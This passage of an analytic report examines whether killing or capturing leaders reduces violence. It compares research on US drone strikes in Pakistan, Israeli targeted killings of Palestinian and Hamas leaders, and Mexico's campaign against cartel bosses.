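| Haqqani network | 4 | 3 |
| Harkat-ul-Jihad al-Islami | 4 | 1 |
| Taliban | 1 | 1 |

The four leaders of the Pakistani Taliban (TTP) who were killed were Baitullah, Hakimullah, Wali ur Rehman and Qari Hussain. Drones had missed Qari Hussain five times. Fazlullah died after the study period. The al-Qaeda leaders killed included Atiyah, who had urged Zarqawi to show restraint in 2005. The Haqqani network is a family-run Afghan militant group allied with the Afghan Taliban, and Harkat-ul-Jihad al-Islami is a jihadist group made up of small cells.

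She uses difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a group's attacks after its leader died and subtracts the change after a strike that missed its target. The outcome is the logarithm of one plus the number of attacks, which keeps a few very violent months from dominating the result. The model includes a constant for each group, since some are always more violent, and one for each month, since violence rose everywhere over the period. It also controls for other drone strikes on the same group and covers the six months before and after each strike.

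Attacks were 47.7 per cent higher in the second month after a drone strike hit its target than after one missed, 70.3 per cent higher in the third month (a coefficient of 0.533, since e^0.533 ≈ 1.70) and 52.5 per cent higher in the sixth. Groups averaged seven attacks a month after a miss, so a hit meant roughly five more attacks in the third month. The estimates for the other months were positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Misses made no detectable difference to attacks over the next six months, and the groups in the two cases had not been on different paths before the strikes.

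The effect faded after about seven months, and the average increase over fifteen months was 17 per cent. If groups had only brought forward planned attacks, they would have carried out fewer later, but Rigterink found no significant drop. The result also held when she controlled for army operations and peace agreements, and when she compared hits and misses on the same leader. For reporting bias alone to produce a significant increase in even one month, the press would have had to report every attack after a hit and only about 65 per cent after a miss.

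The finding is much less secure for al-Qaeda. Rigterink counts 1,849 al-Qaeda attacks by including every branch, but al-Qaeda's core and its branch for the Indian subcontinent carried out only 44 of them. Nearly all the rest came from Iraq, Yemen and North Africa. When she counted only the 44, the estimated effects shrank almost to nothing. She defends the wider count because some branch leaders spent time in the tribal areas, al-Qaeda's core tried to direct the branches, and the strikes were partly meant to weaken them. She concedes that a reader who rejects these arguments may have to conclude that killing a leader doesn't change how often his group attacks.

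If the increase in the wider count came from a loss of control, the death of a man in Waziristan must have loosened control over bombers in Yemen. That is possible, but Zarqawi had acted with little regard for al-Qaeda's leaders while they were alive. The increase also occurred mainly outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. Inside Pakistan, attacks did not rise significantly in any month, and in the fourth month they were about 20 per cent lower.

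The evidence for the TTP itself does not match the headline figure. Rigterink separated al-Qaeda and the Taliban, which she treats as centrally controlled, from the other groups, and found the large increases in those two. For the TTP, the Haqqani network and Harkat-ul-Jihad al-Islami together, attacks did not rise significantly in any month and fell by about 40 per cent in the fourth. These estimates rest on eight deaths, so they can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The one Taliban death is also hard to interpret, because Maulvi Nazir led a South Waziristan faction that had briefly merged with the TTP, but the outcome includes attacks by the Taliban as a whole.

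### Why attacks might have risen

Rigterink's evidence for loss of control includes a rise in unclaimed attacks of about 55 per cent in the third month and 68 per cent in the sixth. New splinter groups became more likely to make their first attack in the third and fifth months, and infighting rose in the third. But infighting is rare in her data, with only forty recorded instances, and the groups that lost leaders already differed in infighting before the strikes. The larger effect on centrally controlled groups is also consistent with loss of control. A death seemed to matter more when it was the first in a group, but this difference was not statistically significant.

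Claimed attacks rose at least as much as unclaimed ones, by about 93 per cent in the third month. Attacks on military targets rose too. Both increases fit signalling or revenge, but total attacks did not rise clearly until the second month, which is late for either motive. Attacks on Americans, the most obvious targets for revenge, did not increase.

There was only weak evidence that the groups had lost capacity. The success rate and the number of victims per attack each fell in only one month, and attacks on harder targets did not fall. The evidence for backlash was also weak. Strikes that killed many civilians were followed by fewer attacks, if anything, but the groups' trends had differed before the strikes, so Rigterink warns against concluding that civilian deaths reduce violence.

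Estimates of civilian deaths from drone strikes in Pakistan vary widely. One well-known count put civilians at 32 per cent of the people killed between 2004 and 2010. Modern War Institute's *Do Targeted Strikes Work?* calculates from the New America Foundation's figures that civilians were 11.2 per cent of casualties from 2002 to 2012 and 3.5 per cent from 2013 to 2020. These estimates are uncertain because militants often sealed off strike sites and American officials tended to count any man of military age as a militant.

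### What hits and misses can't measure

Comparing strikes that killed a leader with strikes that missed him measures only the effect of his death, and leaves out any effect of the attempt itself. A leader who survives a strike may go into hiding, and his control may weaken. If so, the comparison understates how much a targeting campaign reduces leaders' control. It also can't show how violent the groups would have been if no drones had flown over the tribal areas.

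Even if chance decides most misses, the hits came later, in 2012 on average rather than 2010. Rigterink's month constants account for changes that affected every group, but not for a change that affected only one, such as the growth of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. With only fifteen deaths, such a change could matter a great deal.

The comparison also averages very different successions. Another Mehsud took over the TTP after Baitullah's death, and an outsider took over after Hakimullah's. A short-term average misses the breakaways of 2014, which began almost seven months after Hakimullah died and mattered more than that winter's attacks. The comparison doesn't apply to arrests, or to killings by ground troops who might also seize computers and prisoners.

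### Did the groups turn on civilians?

The number of attacks gives little information about their targets. In *Leadership Matters*, Abrahms and Mierau (2017) compared successful with failed strikes in the Afghanistan-Pakistan region and in Israel and the Palestinian territories. In both regions, groups shifted their violence from military to civilian targets after successful strikes. Abrahms and Mierau tested several explanations and found the strongest evidence for the idea that a leader's death gives power to lower-ranking members who have fewer scruples about killing civilians. They also describe occasions when Taliban leaders tried and failed to stop such killings.

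Abrahms and Mierau's data on Pakistan are coarser than Rigterink's. The New America Foundation's list of strikes puts the TTP, the Afghan Taliban and several other groups under one name, and it omits failed strikes on leaders from 2012 onward. Abrahms and Mierau therefore treated every militant in the region as a member of one organization and ended their analysis in 2011. Rigterink objects that successful strikes on leaders became more common over the years. If militants were also becoming less careful about civilians for other reasons, a single series would make it look as if the successful strikes had caused the change.

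She considers her results similar to theirs, but hers do not show a shift towards civilians. Her category of attacks on civilian targets includes almost all attacks (5.06 of the 5.07 per group each month), so its rise after a hit reflects the rise in the total. Attacks on private targets, a narrower category, rose by 48 per cent in the third month, but attacks on military targets rose by 72 per cent. This looks more like a general rise in violence than a change of target.

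Abrahms's study with Mierau blames subordinates, but he has also pointed to successors. After an American drone killed the head of the Afghan Taliban in 2016, he told Foreign Policy that "the replacement is actually more extreme". The TTP's history only partly supports this explanation. Fazlullah may have been harsher than Hakimullah, and his group claimed responsibility for the school massacre, but Noor Wali ordered more restraint than either of them.

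### Lower-ranking commanders in the Khorasan branch

If a group's restraint depends on whoever supervises its fighters, that person may not be its top leader. *Targeting quality or quantity?* (Jadoon, Mines and Milton, 2023) applies this idea to the Islamic State's Khorasan branch. Senior leaders under threat delegate operations to local commanders, who then control the fighters. Killing a local commander should therefore loosen control, and increase indiscriminate violence, more than killing the emir. The paper tests this with weekly records of attacks and leadership losses in 72 Afghan districts between 2015 and 2019.

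The branch suits such a test because it lost many leaders at every level. *Taking Aim*, an earlier study from the Combating Terrorism Center, counted 399 leaders in Afghanistan and 149 in Pakistan who died, surrendered or were captured between 2015 and 2018. Most were local figures such as recruiters, financiers and bomb-makers. American and Afghan forces killed four emirs in just over two years. All four were Pakistanis, and at least two, Hafiz Saeed Khan and Abu Sayed Bajauri, had been TTP commanders. The branch thus gained its first leader from the TTP's split and continued to gain experienced replacements because of the TTP's troubles.

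The losses reduced the number of attacks by the branch but did not at first reduce the number of people it killed. Its attacks in Afghanistan fell from 101 in 2017 to 57 in 2018, while the number of people it killed rose from 688 to 843, or from about 7 to 15 per attack. A few suicide bombings in Kabul and the eastern province of Nangarhar account for much of the increase. Suicide bombings in a capital take planning, so the higher death toll per attack is not clear evidence that the branch had lost control of its fighters. It soon lost the ability to keep up such bombings, and in the first seven months of 2019 it carried out 28 attacks, which caused 94 casualties.

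Location mattered as much as rank. Of the 399 losses, 251 were in Nangarhar, where the branch kept fighting with the help of mountain routes to Pakistan and other militant groups. In Jowzjan, a remote northern province, it lost four recruitment chiefs in the first four months of 2018. It carried out one attack there that year and none in the first seven months of 2019. Losing middle-ranking men seems to have destroyed the branch in Jowzjan rather than leaving its fighters unrestrained, although the Afghan Taliban were also fighting it there.

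Rigterink's data offer a rough check on the idea that rank matters. The increase in attacks was weaker when she widened her definition of a leader from the men Stanford's researchers recognise to anyone press reports called a commander or senior figure. One would expect a stronger increase if lower-ranking deaths did more damage to control. But the wider definition also includes men whose importance officials had exaggerated, and the data count attacks across a whole group without showing whether attacks in a particular district became less discriminate.

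### Studies that found less violence

Other researchers have concluded that the drones reduced violence in the tribal areas. Johnston and Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, studied the years 2007 to 2011, using the fact that weather and other chance factors affect whether a strike takes place in a given week. They found fewer and less deadly militant attacks in weeks with strikes, and fewer attacks on tribal elders, whom militants often killed for cooperating with the state.

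In *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore (2019) compared parts of the tribal areas where Pakistan allowed American drones to fly with parts where it did not. They estimate that the programme cut insurgent attacks in the affected area by 9 to 13 a month, from about 21 a month in the year before it began. The estimate covers the whole programme, including the effect of constant surveillance on men who were never hit.

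These results seem to contradict Rigterink's, but the studies measure different things. Johnston and Sarbahi looked at all strikes, many of them on ordinary fighters, and Mir and Moore looked at whether drones were present. Rigterink estimated only the added effect of a leader's death once a drone has fired. Constant surveillance could reduce violence even if a leader's death increased it for a few months. The studies also cover different periods. A drop that lasts a week or two may only mean that attacks were delayed, and the increase Rigterink found began in the second month.

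The studies also differ in where they count violence. The two that found a reduction counted attacks in the tribal areas, while Rigterink counted attacks worldwide. She considers the worldwide measure more relevant because the United States justified the strikes by the threat from groups with global reach. The studies disagree less about Pakistan itself than the headlines suggest, since her estimates show no increase there either.

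Strikes could also plausibly have weakened the TTP without killing its leader. *Lethal Targeting and Adaptation Failure in Terrorist Groups* (2024) argues that leaders can learn to avoid surveillance, but their fighters tend to resist the tiresome precautions. Leaders of decentralized groups with little money struggle to enforce them. A loose alliance like the TTP would therefore be expected to keep exposing its men to drones for longer than a disciplined organization. Mir's earlier paper, *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?* (2018), describes how leaders under surveillance cut themselves off from their men. Mir takes this as a sign that the campaign was working, while Rigterink cites it as evidence that leaders were losing control. They may both be right, because commanders who can't safely give orders will organize fewer attacks but also prevent fewer.

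## Palestinian groups in the second intifada and after October 2023

Israel killed well over a hundred Palestinian militants in targeted operations during the second intifada, the uprising that began in September 2000. Armed groups responded very differently to losing leaders. The Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine avenged its leader by killing an Israeli minister. The al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades took up suicide bombing within two weeks of losing a commander. Hamas lost two leaders in a month and then attacked less. Scholars have used the Brigades as an example of fighters who attack civilians when leaders cannot restrain them, but competition with Hamas explains the Brigades' move to suicide bombing about as well. Since October 2023 Israel has killed most of Hamas's senior leaders, and the movement has made larger concessions under a leader whom many consider a hardliner.

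### The Popular Front after Abu Ali Mustafa

The Popular Front, a Marxist nationalist group, became notorious for hijacking airliners around 1970. Its founder, George Habash, retired in July 2000, and his deputy, Abu Ali Mustafa, whom Israel had let return to the West Bank the year before, took over. According to Human Rights Watch's *Structures and Strategies of the Perpetrator Organizations*, a chapter of its 2002 study of suicide bombing, the group's new platform still rejected the Oslo peace accords but accepted that the Palestinian Authority now existed.

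On 27 August 2001 Israeli missiles killed Abu Ali Mustafa, the leader of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP), in his office in Ramallah. Israel accused him of directing car bombings, so the group was probably already carrying out attacks before he died. Eight days later it set off four car bombs in Jerusalem within seven hours, injuring nine people. On 17 October its gunmen shot dead Rehavam Ze'evi, Israel's tourism minister, in a Jerusalem hotel. The PFLP's armed wing, renamed after Mustafa, claimed the killing.

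This looks like retaliation, since the group claimed the attack and chose a victim of comparable rank. The choice of Ahmad Sa'adat as successor may also have contributed, as he had a reputation as a hardliner. Israel and the Palestinian Authority accused him of ordering the murder, but Israel's attorney general decided in 2006 that there was too little evidence to charge him with it.

The group then carried out three suicide bombings between February and May 2002, killing six people. The Palestinian Authority had already arrested Sa'adat on 15 January. Human Rights Watch describes the group's command as centralized and notes that the group never blamed its armed wing for acting alone. By February every other major faction was using suicide bombers, so the Popular Front may simply have been keeping up with them.

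### Raed Karmi and the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades

Militants loyal to Fatah, the party of Palestinian president Yasser Arafat, formed the Brigades in West Bank refugee camps in late 2000 and early 2001. The Brigades had no overall commander. A Popular Front member in Jenin told Human Rights Watch that a brigade was "any five or six guys who call themselves that". Raed Karmi led the men in Tulkarm. PBS NewsHour's *Palestinians Accuse Israel of Killing Militant* (2002) reported that he had admitted to at least two shooting attacks on Israelis, and an Israeli cabinet minister called him "a ticking bomb".

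In mid-December 2001 Arafat called a ceasefire under international pressure. According to Human Rights Watch's 2002 study *Erased In A Moment*, the factions stopped suicide bombings for about four weeks, though other attacks continued. On 14 January 2002 a bomb killed Karmi near his hideout. Israel would neither confirm nor deny responsibility. Within hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bomb Kills Palestinian Militia Chief*, the Brigades claimed responsibility for killing an Israeli soldier on the road to Tulkarm. Three days later one of their gunmen killed six people at a bat mitzvah party in Hadera.

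On 22 January 2002 Israeli troops killed Hamas's military chief in the West Bank and three other members. The Institute for Palestine Studies' *Tuesday, January 22, 2002* records that a gunman from the al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades then opened fire in West Jerusalem and wounded 16 people. On 27 January Wafa Idris blew herself up in the city centre, killing one person and injuring more than 100. It was the Brigades' first suicide bombing and the first by a Palestinian woman. By the end of August the Brigades had claimed at least 12 of that year's 38 suicide bombings against Israeli civilians.

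Critics of the killing argued that it had destroyed a working truce. Dawn's *Sharon helping stoke flames of unrest* (2002), an opinion article from the week of Karmi's death, noted that no Israeli civilian had died since Arafat's call, while Israel had killed more than 18 Palestinians. But the truce was already weakening. The Palestine-Israel Journal's chronology for January 2002 records that Hamas killed four soldiers near Rafah and that Israel responded by demolishing 73 homes. Israel had also intercepted a ship carrying some 50 tonnes of weapons that it said were meant for the Palestinian Authority.

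Karmi's death very probably caused the shootings of the next few days. It is harder to say whether it led the Brigades to adopt suicide bombing, because another Israeli raid and round of revenge came in between. The Brigades had also attacked civilians before he died, shooting at settlers many times and claiming an indiscriminate shooting in the Israeli town of Afula in November 2001.

### What Abrahms and Potter found

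Abrahms and Potter use the Brigades to illustrate the argument that weak leaders lose control of their fighters. They also compare militant groups in the Middle East and North Africa. *Explaining Violence Against Civilians* (Stam and Potter, 2013), an earlier version of the research, gives the number of groups as more than a hundred. Attacks on civilians were as common among groups whose leaders struggled to get instructions to their members as among those without centralized leadership. Abrahms adds that operatives became more inclined to attack civilians the further they travelled from their leaders. Abrahms and Potter also report that violence became less selective after drone strikes in Pakistan.

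Comparing groups cannot show whether weakened leadership or attacks on civilians came first, because a government may work hardest to break up the leadership of groups that already kill civilians. Abrahms and Potter use a case study of the al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades to trace the process. They argue that the group turned to terrorism in the second intifada because pressure on its leaders freed low-level members to attack civilians, as they already wanted to.

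On the Brigades and Fatah, Abrahms and Potter cite published accounts by other people, including the Human Rights Watch study, a Council on Foreign Relations profile, a Crisis Group report on the West Bank and articles by scholars of the Palestinian movement. The 2013 version attributed the group's change to "decapitation strikes", while the published article attributes it to "pressure on leadership". The later wording is easier to defend, since it covers Arafat's confinement to Ramallah from December 2001, which weakened him without removing him.

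Human Rights Watch's interviews and documents support part of the argument. On 7 February 2002 Fatah's leaders reportedly met in secret and decided to dissolve the Brigades. A statement from Gaza accepted the decision, but a fax from the West Bank rejected it. That May Fatah tried again to stop attacks inside Israel, but local commanders ignored it. "Fatah may say stop, but no one will listen," a Fatah committee member said. In more than twenty collections of captured documents released by Israel, Human Rights Watch found no substantive evidence of a military chain of command up to Arafat, although one Tulkarm commander insisted that he took his orders from Arafat.

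Fatah's leaders had little control over the Brigades from the start, which weakens the argument. The group was as loosely organized in early 2001 as in early 2002, so its structure alone can't explain why it began suicide bombing when it did. Low-ranking members also weren't acting against their own commanders. Nasr Awais, one of the main commanders in the northern West Bank, promised in a March 2002 leaflet to continue despite Arafat's ceasefires and wrote that his men would compete "over who will become a martyr first".

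Many Palestinian analysts and Fatah members gave Human Rights Watch another explanation, that the Brigades took up suicide bombing to win back supporters as Hamas gained popularity and corruption damaged Fatah. The Brigades' methods fit this explanation, since they claimed their attacks under Fatah's emblem and a female bomber guaranteed wide attention. *Tug of War*, a study that fits a model of outbidding to the rivalry between Hamas and Fatah, finds that competition from Hamas led Fatah to use more terrorism. The model also allows for the opposite effect, in which a group gives up trying to win support through violence because it sees that it cannot succeed.

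The two explanations are compatible, since competition gave local commanders a reason to bomb civilians and Fatah's weakness meant nobody could stop them. Karmi's death gave them an occasion, but if competition was the main motive, they would probably have found another occasion.

### Yassin, Rantisi and the fall in suicide bombings

Hamas had the central control that the Brigades lacked. Its founder, Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, said in 2001 that the political wing made policy and the military wing carried it out. The commander of the military wing, Salah Shehadah, said much the same before Israel killed him in July 2002. On 31 July 2001, a missile killed two Hamas political leaders in Nablus, and nine days later the group bombed a Jerusalem pizzeria, killing 15 people. But Hamas did not attack only in revenge. It said it timed the March 2002 bombing of a hotel in Netanya, which killed about 30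 people at a Passover meal, to coincide with an Arab summit in Beirut.

Israeli helicopters killed Yassin outside a mosque in Gaza City on 22 March 2004. On 17 April another strike killed Abdel Aziz al-Rantisi, who had replaced him as leader in Gaza. Hamas promised revenge and kept its next Gaza leader's name secret. Its first major bombing afterwards was on 31 August, when two attackers killed 16 people on buses in Beersheba. The table gives approximate Israeli figures for all Palestinian groups together, and other counts differ by a few attacks a year.

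| Year | Suicide attacks | Deaths in them | Rockets landing from Gaza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 35 | 85 | 4 |
| 2002 | 60 | 220 | 35 |
| 2003 | 26 | 142 | 155 |
| 2004 | 15 | 55 | 281 |
| 2005 | 7 | 22 | 179 |
| 2006 | 4 | 15 | 946 |

Israeli officials credit the decline to killings, arrests and the barrier Israel began building in the West Bank in 2002. Replacing a dead bomb-maker takes years, and commanders hiding from drones and informers have less time to plan. START's literature review *Applying pressure to a radical Islamist VEO with ‘no clear charismatic leader’* (2012) cites a 2006 article in which Avishag Gordon argued that Israel's targeting of leaders may at first have raised recruitment but eventually stopped 80 per cent of planned suicide attacks. That percentage depends on Israel's knowledge of planned attacks that never happened, and it does not separate plots that failed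 because a leader was dead from those that failed because soldiers had arrested the bomber.

The killings of Yassin and Rantisi in 2004 cannot have started the decline in suicide attacks, which fell by 57 per cent in 2003, 42 per cent in 2004 and 53 per cent in 2005. The decline followed Israel's reoccupation of West Bank cities in the spring of 2002, during which it detained thousands of people and gained a permanent ability to raid the cities. The barrier can explain only part of the decline, because Israel did not finish the first long stretch until the summer of 2003. Williams, in a University of Chicago master's thesis, uses the occupation to argue that informers and mostly non-lethal measures suppress violence better than killing does. The sequence fits his argument, but Israel was killing commanders throughout, so it is impossible to tell what arrests alone would have achieved.

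Hamas also had political reasons to stop suicide attacks. Rantisi himself had offered a ten-year truce in January 2004 in return for a state in the West Bank and Gaza. Arafat died that November, and his successor, Mahmoud Abbas, negotiated a period of calm that Hamas joined in March 2005. Hamas then won the parliamentary election of January 2006. The deaths of the two Gaza leaders had moved authority to Khaled Mashaal and the other exiles in Damascus, whom some analysts considered more committed to armed struggle. If the choice of successor had driven Hamas's violence, suicide attacks should have risen. Instead, the group fired more rockets from Gaza, which could cross a fence but killed far fewer people.

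### The argument about ceasefires

The strongest case against the killings concerns their effect on particular truces. In 2003 the main factions declared a ceasefire at the end of June. Israel continued to raid the West Bank and kill militants there, and on 19 August a Hamas bomber from Hebron killed 23 people on a Jerusalem bus. Two days later Israel killed Ismail Abu Shanab, a Hamas leader who had supported the truce, and Hamas and Islamic Jihad formally ended it. Abu Shanab was a moderate only by comparison, since he had told Human Rights Watch the year before that the attacks were aimed at Arafat as well as at Israelis.

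Not every truce fits the pattern. The Palestinian Authority also obtained a pause in suicide bombings in June 2001, but it had lapsed about two weeks before the missile strike in Nablus that July. Human Rights Watch found that some attacks followed assassinations while others seemed meant to disrupt negotiations. Supporters of the killings argue that armed groups use truces to rearm. Removals seem to have shortened at least two ceasefires, those of 2002 and 2003, but they were not the only threat to either. Nobody knows how long those ceasefires would have lasted, so it is unclear whether the renewed fighting killed more people than the longer campaign saved.

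### Hamas since October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took 251 hostages. Israel's war in Gaza has since killed more than 74,000 people, according to the Hamas-run health ministry. The dead include 10 of the 16 men who led Hamas in Gaza before the attack and most of its military council, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *The gun or the olive branch*. The number of Hamas fighters killed is less clear. The same paper cites an Israeli intelligence estimate that about 9,000 of 35,000 Hamas and Islamic Jihad fighters had been killed, while the Israeli army claims to have killed more than 24,000 combatants.

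| Head of Hamas | In post | How he or they lost the post |
|---|---|---|
| Ismail Haniyeh | 2017 to July 2024 | Explosion in Tehran |
| Yahya Sinwar | August to October 2024 | Killed fighting Israeli troops in Rafah |
| Five-man committee | October 2024 to July 2026 | Replaced after an election |
| Khalil al-Hayya | Since July 2026 | |

Haniyeh lived in Qatar and dealt regularly with the governments mediating between Hamas and Israel. Appointing Sinwar, who had planned the October attack, put a more hardline leader in charge. But it affected the negotiations less than one would expect from the change in leader, because Sinwar had run Gaza throughout and his men held the hostages. Hamas and Israel reached no deal during his ten weeks as overall leader.

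American officials had called Sinwar the main obstacle to a ceasefire, and a ceasefire began three months after his death. Yet Hamas repeated its earlier demands for a full Israeli withdrawal and an end to the war. Hezbollah, its Lebanese ally, had already accepted a truce after heavy losses, and the incoming Trump administration was pressing both Israel and Hamas. Israel resumed the war in March 2025. That September it bombed a meeting of Hamas's negotiators in Qatar, killing one of Hayya's sons and several aides but missing Hayya. A month later Hamas accepted the ceasefire that is still nominally in force. The strike may have frightened the negotiators, but it also angered Washington, which then pushed Israel harder to settle.

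Hayya probably owes his position to the killings. *Who is Khalil Al-Hayya, the Hamas leader who met Kushner in Cairo?* (Al-Mughrabi and Perry, 2026) traces his rise to the deaths of other leaders. Before the war he was a deputy to Sinwar, and few people expected him to lead the whole movement. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic profile of him, Sinwar told him and several colleagues to leave Gaza before the attack, which probably helped him survive. One Hamas source told the newspaper that the deaths of Haniyeh, Sinwar and others had left Hayya as the obvious candidate. Another thought that Israel's repeated strikes on his home and the deaths of four of his sons since 2008 had raised his standing above that of more senior figures.

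Khalil al-Hayya's opponent in the election was Mashaal. *They Said No to 'Surrender'* (Halabi, 2026), a Hebrew report, cites a source close to the leadership who said that Mashaal's camp wanted to move towards the moderate Arab states, while the Gaza camp wanted to keep the militant line and the alliance with Iran. *'Forced compromise'* (Ben Ari, 2026) gives the result as 35 votes to 34, but a Hamas official claimed an "overwhelming majority", according to *Hamas says Khalil al-Hayya elected as group's new chief* (AFP, 2026). *Hamas elects Khalil al-Hayya as head of its political bureau* (Xinhua, 2026) puts the council that voted at around 50 members, too few to cast 69 votes. A one-vote win would mean that Hamas came close to choosing a leader who wanted to change course.

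Ben Ari expected Hayya to keep Hamas's demands. But ten days after the election, sources told AFP that Hamas was moving towards a deal on giving up its weapons (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Hamas Moving Towards Gaza Disarmament Deal*, 2026). In August Hayya met the American envoy Jared Kushner in Cairo. The European Council on Foreign Relations reports that Hamas has agreed to give up governing Gaza and is open to putting its weapons out of use in stages. It attributes the change to an alliance between moderates and pragmatists, and to the war, in which Hamas lost nearly all its heavy weapons and found that it could not rely on its allies. Its report draws on interviews with 11 senior Hamas figures, who had an interest in seeming flexible to a European audience.

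Hayya was the more hardline candidate, but he has conceded more than Haniyeh did. Pressure on Hamas seems to have shaped its terms more than its leader's reputation did. By late November the concessions had stalled. Europa Press' *Hamás tilda de "inaceptables" los ataques de Israel a Gaza* reports that the transfer of government in Gaza was stuck, with each side accusing the other, and that Israel's defence minister had threatened to displace a million people if Hamas did not disarm. After Israeli strikes killed three senior officials in three days, Hayya said that Hamas was discussing a response with other factions, according to The Times of Israel's *Hamas chief*.

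Hamas has not formally split, but the leadership in Gaza is in dispute. A September election for Gaza leader deadlocked because some delegates cast blank ballots, i24NEWS reported in *Blank ballots deadlock Hamas Gaza leadership election* (2026). One candidate, Nizar Awadallah, belongs to the old guard and narrowly lost to Sinwar in 2021. The other, Ali al-Amoudi, leads a network that gained power inside Gaza during the war, according to Sky News Arabia's *Struggle for the Leadership of Hamas in Gaza*, which relays an Israeli newspaper's account. He was Sinwar's chief of staff and already runs much of the movement there. World Israel News, a strongly partisan outlet, says in *Sentenced to three life terms, freed in Shalit deal* (2026) that Hayya backs al-Amoudi and that al-Amoudi's faction wants to rebuild the armed wing and continue the war. An Israeli attempt to kill al-Amoudi in early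 October appears to have failed.

The armed wing is under strain too. Israel National News' *Targeted killings deepen crisis within Hamas*, citing the Israeli broadcaster Kan, describes quarrels over appointments, friction between the Rafah and Khan Younis brigades, and veterans who distrust new recruits. The sources are anonymous and the account serves Israel's interests, but even so it reports no breakaway faction.

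## Mexican cartels after the loss of their bosses

Between 2006 and 2012 Mexico's security forces captured or killed more than 25 cartel bosses and 160 of their lieutenants, while drug-related killings rose by almost 300 per cent. One study of those years finds that homicides rose by about a third for six months in the places where a boss was captured or killed. This is probably stronger evidence that removing leaders does harm than there is for any of the militant groups, though the effect seems too local and too brief to explain most of the national increase. More recently, factions of the Sinaloa cartel began fighting each other after it lost Ismael Zambada in 2024, but the Jalisco cartel had not visibly split by October 2026, almost eight months after Mexican forces killed its founder, Nemesio Oseguera, known as "El Mencho".

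In February 2025 the US State Department designated both cartels and four other Mexican groups as foreign terrorist organizations. But most of their members join for money rather than a cause, so a cartel depends less on its founder's ideas than Aum Shinrikyo or the Shining Path did, and it has plenty of people willing to take over. Good Authority notes that the profits also give people inside and outside a cartel a reason to fight over a vacant post.

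Cartel violence is in one respect easier to measure than militant violence, because researchers in Mexico can use death certificates instead of press reports. The certificates cover every municipality and go back years before the campaign against the bosses began. But they miss people whose bodies are never found, and Mexico had about 128,000 missing people by June 2025.

### The kingpin strategy

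Felipe Calderón became president in December 2006 and sent 6,500 federal troops to his home state of Michoacán. By 2011 about 45,000 troops were fighting the drug trade. In March 2009 his government published a list of the 37 most wanted traffickers, and by January 2011 it had captured or killed 20 of them, twice the number of bosses that the two previous governments had caught. Calderón's government seized a fifth less cocaine than was seized in the previous six years, so its policy differed mainly in pursuing leaders and using troops.

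Mexicans disagreed about whether removing cartel bosses caused the killing. The security analyst Eduardo Guerrero said it did. Alejandro Poiré, the president's security spokesman, and María Teresa Martínez replied that the government intervened where rival cartels were already fighting. Other researchers pointed to Colombia, where larger drug seizures had raised the price of cocaine and made Mexican smuggling routes more valuable.

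In *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (2015), Gabriela Calderón, Robles and colleagues tried to separate the removals' effect on violence from the rise already under way. They studied 18 leaders and 119 lieutenants from seven cartels, whom the government captured or killed in 73 municipalities between December 2006 and December 2010. The leaders ran whole cartels, while each lieutenant ran the business in one area and supervised the local cells.

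Death certificates do not record whether a cartel was responsible, and the government's count of drug killings began only in December 2006. Calderón and colleagues therefore tested more than a million combinations of age and sex groups and found that homicides of men aged 15 to 39 best matched the government's count. They used these homicides as a stand-in for killings between cartels, and counted all other homicides as violence against the general population.

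They made two comparisons. The first used only municipalities that had lost a leader or lieutenant, and relied on the removals having happened at different times. Like Rigterink's model of the drone strikes, it included constants, in this case one for each municipality and one for each month. The second used the synthetic control method. To estimate what would have happened in each municipality without the removal, they built a weighted average of untouched municipalities whose homicides had followed a similar path over the previous five and a half years. They left out Ciudad Juárez, which had a fifth of all drug killings and no plausible match.

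The table shows the change in monthly homicides according to the second comparison. Asterisks mark estimates that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Who fell | Where | Months afterwards | Men aged 15 to 39 | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Same municipality | 1 to 6 | +36.5%* | +34.0%* |
| Leader | Same municipality | 7 to 12 | +19.4% | +33.6% |
| Leader | Neighbouring municipalities | 1 to 6 | −1.9% | +12.3% |
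| Leader | Neighbouring municipalities | 7 to 12 | −4.0% | +29.9%* |
| Lieutenant | Same municipality | 1 to 6 | +9.2% | +2.4% |
| Lieutenant | Same municipality | 7 to 12 | −8.3% | −3.9% |
| Lieutenant | Neighbouring municipalities | 1 to 6 | +5.9% | +7.0% |
| Lieutenant | Neighbouring municipalities | 7 to 12 | +4.4% | +11.6% |

The first comparison gave similar results for leaders, with increases of 31.2 per cent among men aged 15 to 39 and 33.9 per cent among everyone else in the first six months. The loss of a lieutenant made no clear difference in the municipality where he was removed. It did matter in neighbouring municipalities with a port, an airport or landing field, a rail freight crossing or a border crossing, which cartels value for moving drugs. The official count of cartel killings in those municipalities rose by 51.8 per cent more than in other neighbouring municipalities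 during the first six months.

For leaders the corresponding figure was 165 per cent, which Calderón and colleagues describe as a substantial increase. That figure is relative to other neighbouring municipalities, where the same model estimates a fall of about 30 per cent, so the estimated rise in these valuable places is about 86 per cent. The effect was significant in the government's data but not in the death certificates.

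The 18 leaders were removed in 13 municipalities, while drug killings took place in 1,132. Raising homicides by a third for half a year in 13 places is far too little to triple or quadruple them nationally. The study may miss part of the effect, though, because losing a boss may unsettle every area where his cartel operates, and it counts many of those areas as unaffected. It also has no record of failed attempts to catch a boss, the kind of data Rigterink used for Pakistan, and it cannot rule out that a turf war broke out shortly before a capture and made it easier.

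Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2015), in *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, mapped where each cartel operated. They found a large, lasting rise in homicides where the government captured a boss and a smaller rise elsewhere in his cartel's territory. The extra victims were mainly working-age men. Domestic violence and infant mortality did not change, which suggests that the captures did not simply coincide with a general decline in living conditions. They also found that the first major military operations did not themselves raise homicides, so the captures are a more likely cause than the troops' arrival.

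### Who does the killing after a boss falls

Calderón and colleagues suggest four ways in which removing a leader could increase violence. Members may fight over the succession, rival cartels may attack a weakened competitor, the cartel may strike back at the state, and local cells may escape the leadership's control. Moving drugs across Mexico requires coordination from above, so a cell without it may find extortion and kidnapping easier, and these crimes harm ordinary residents.

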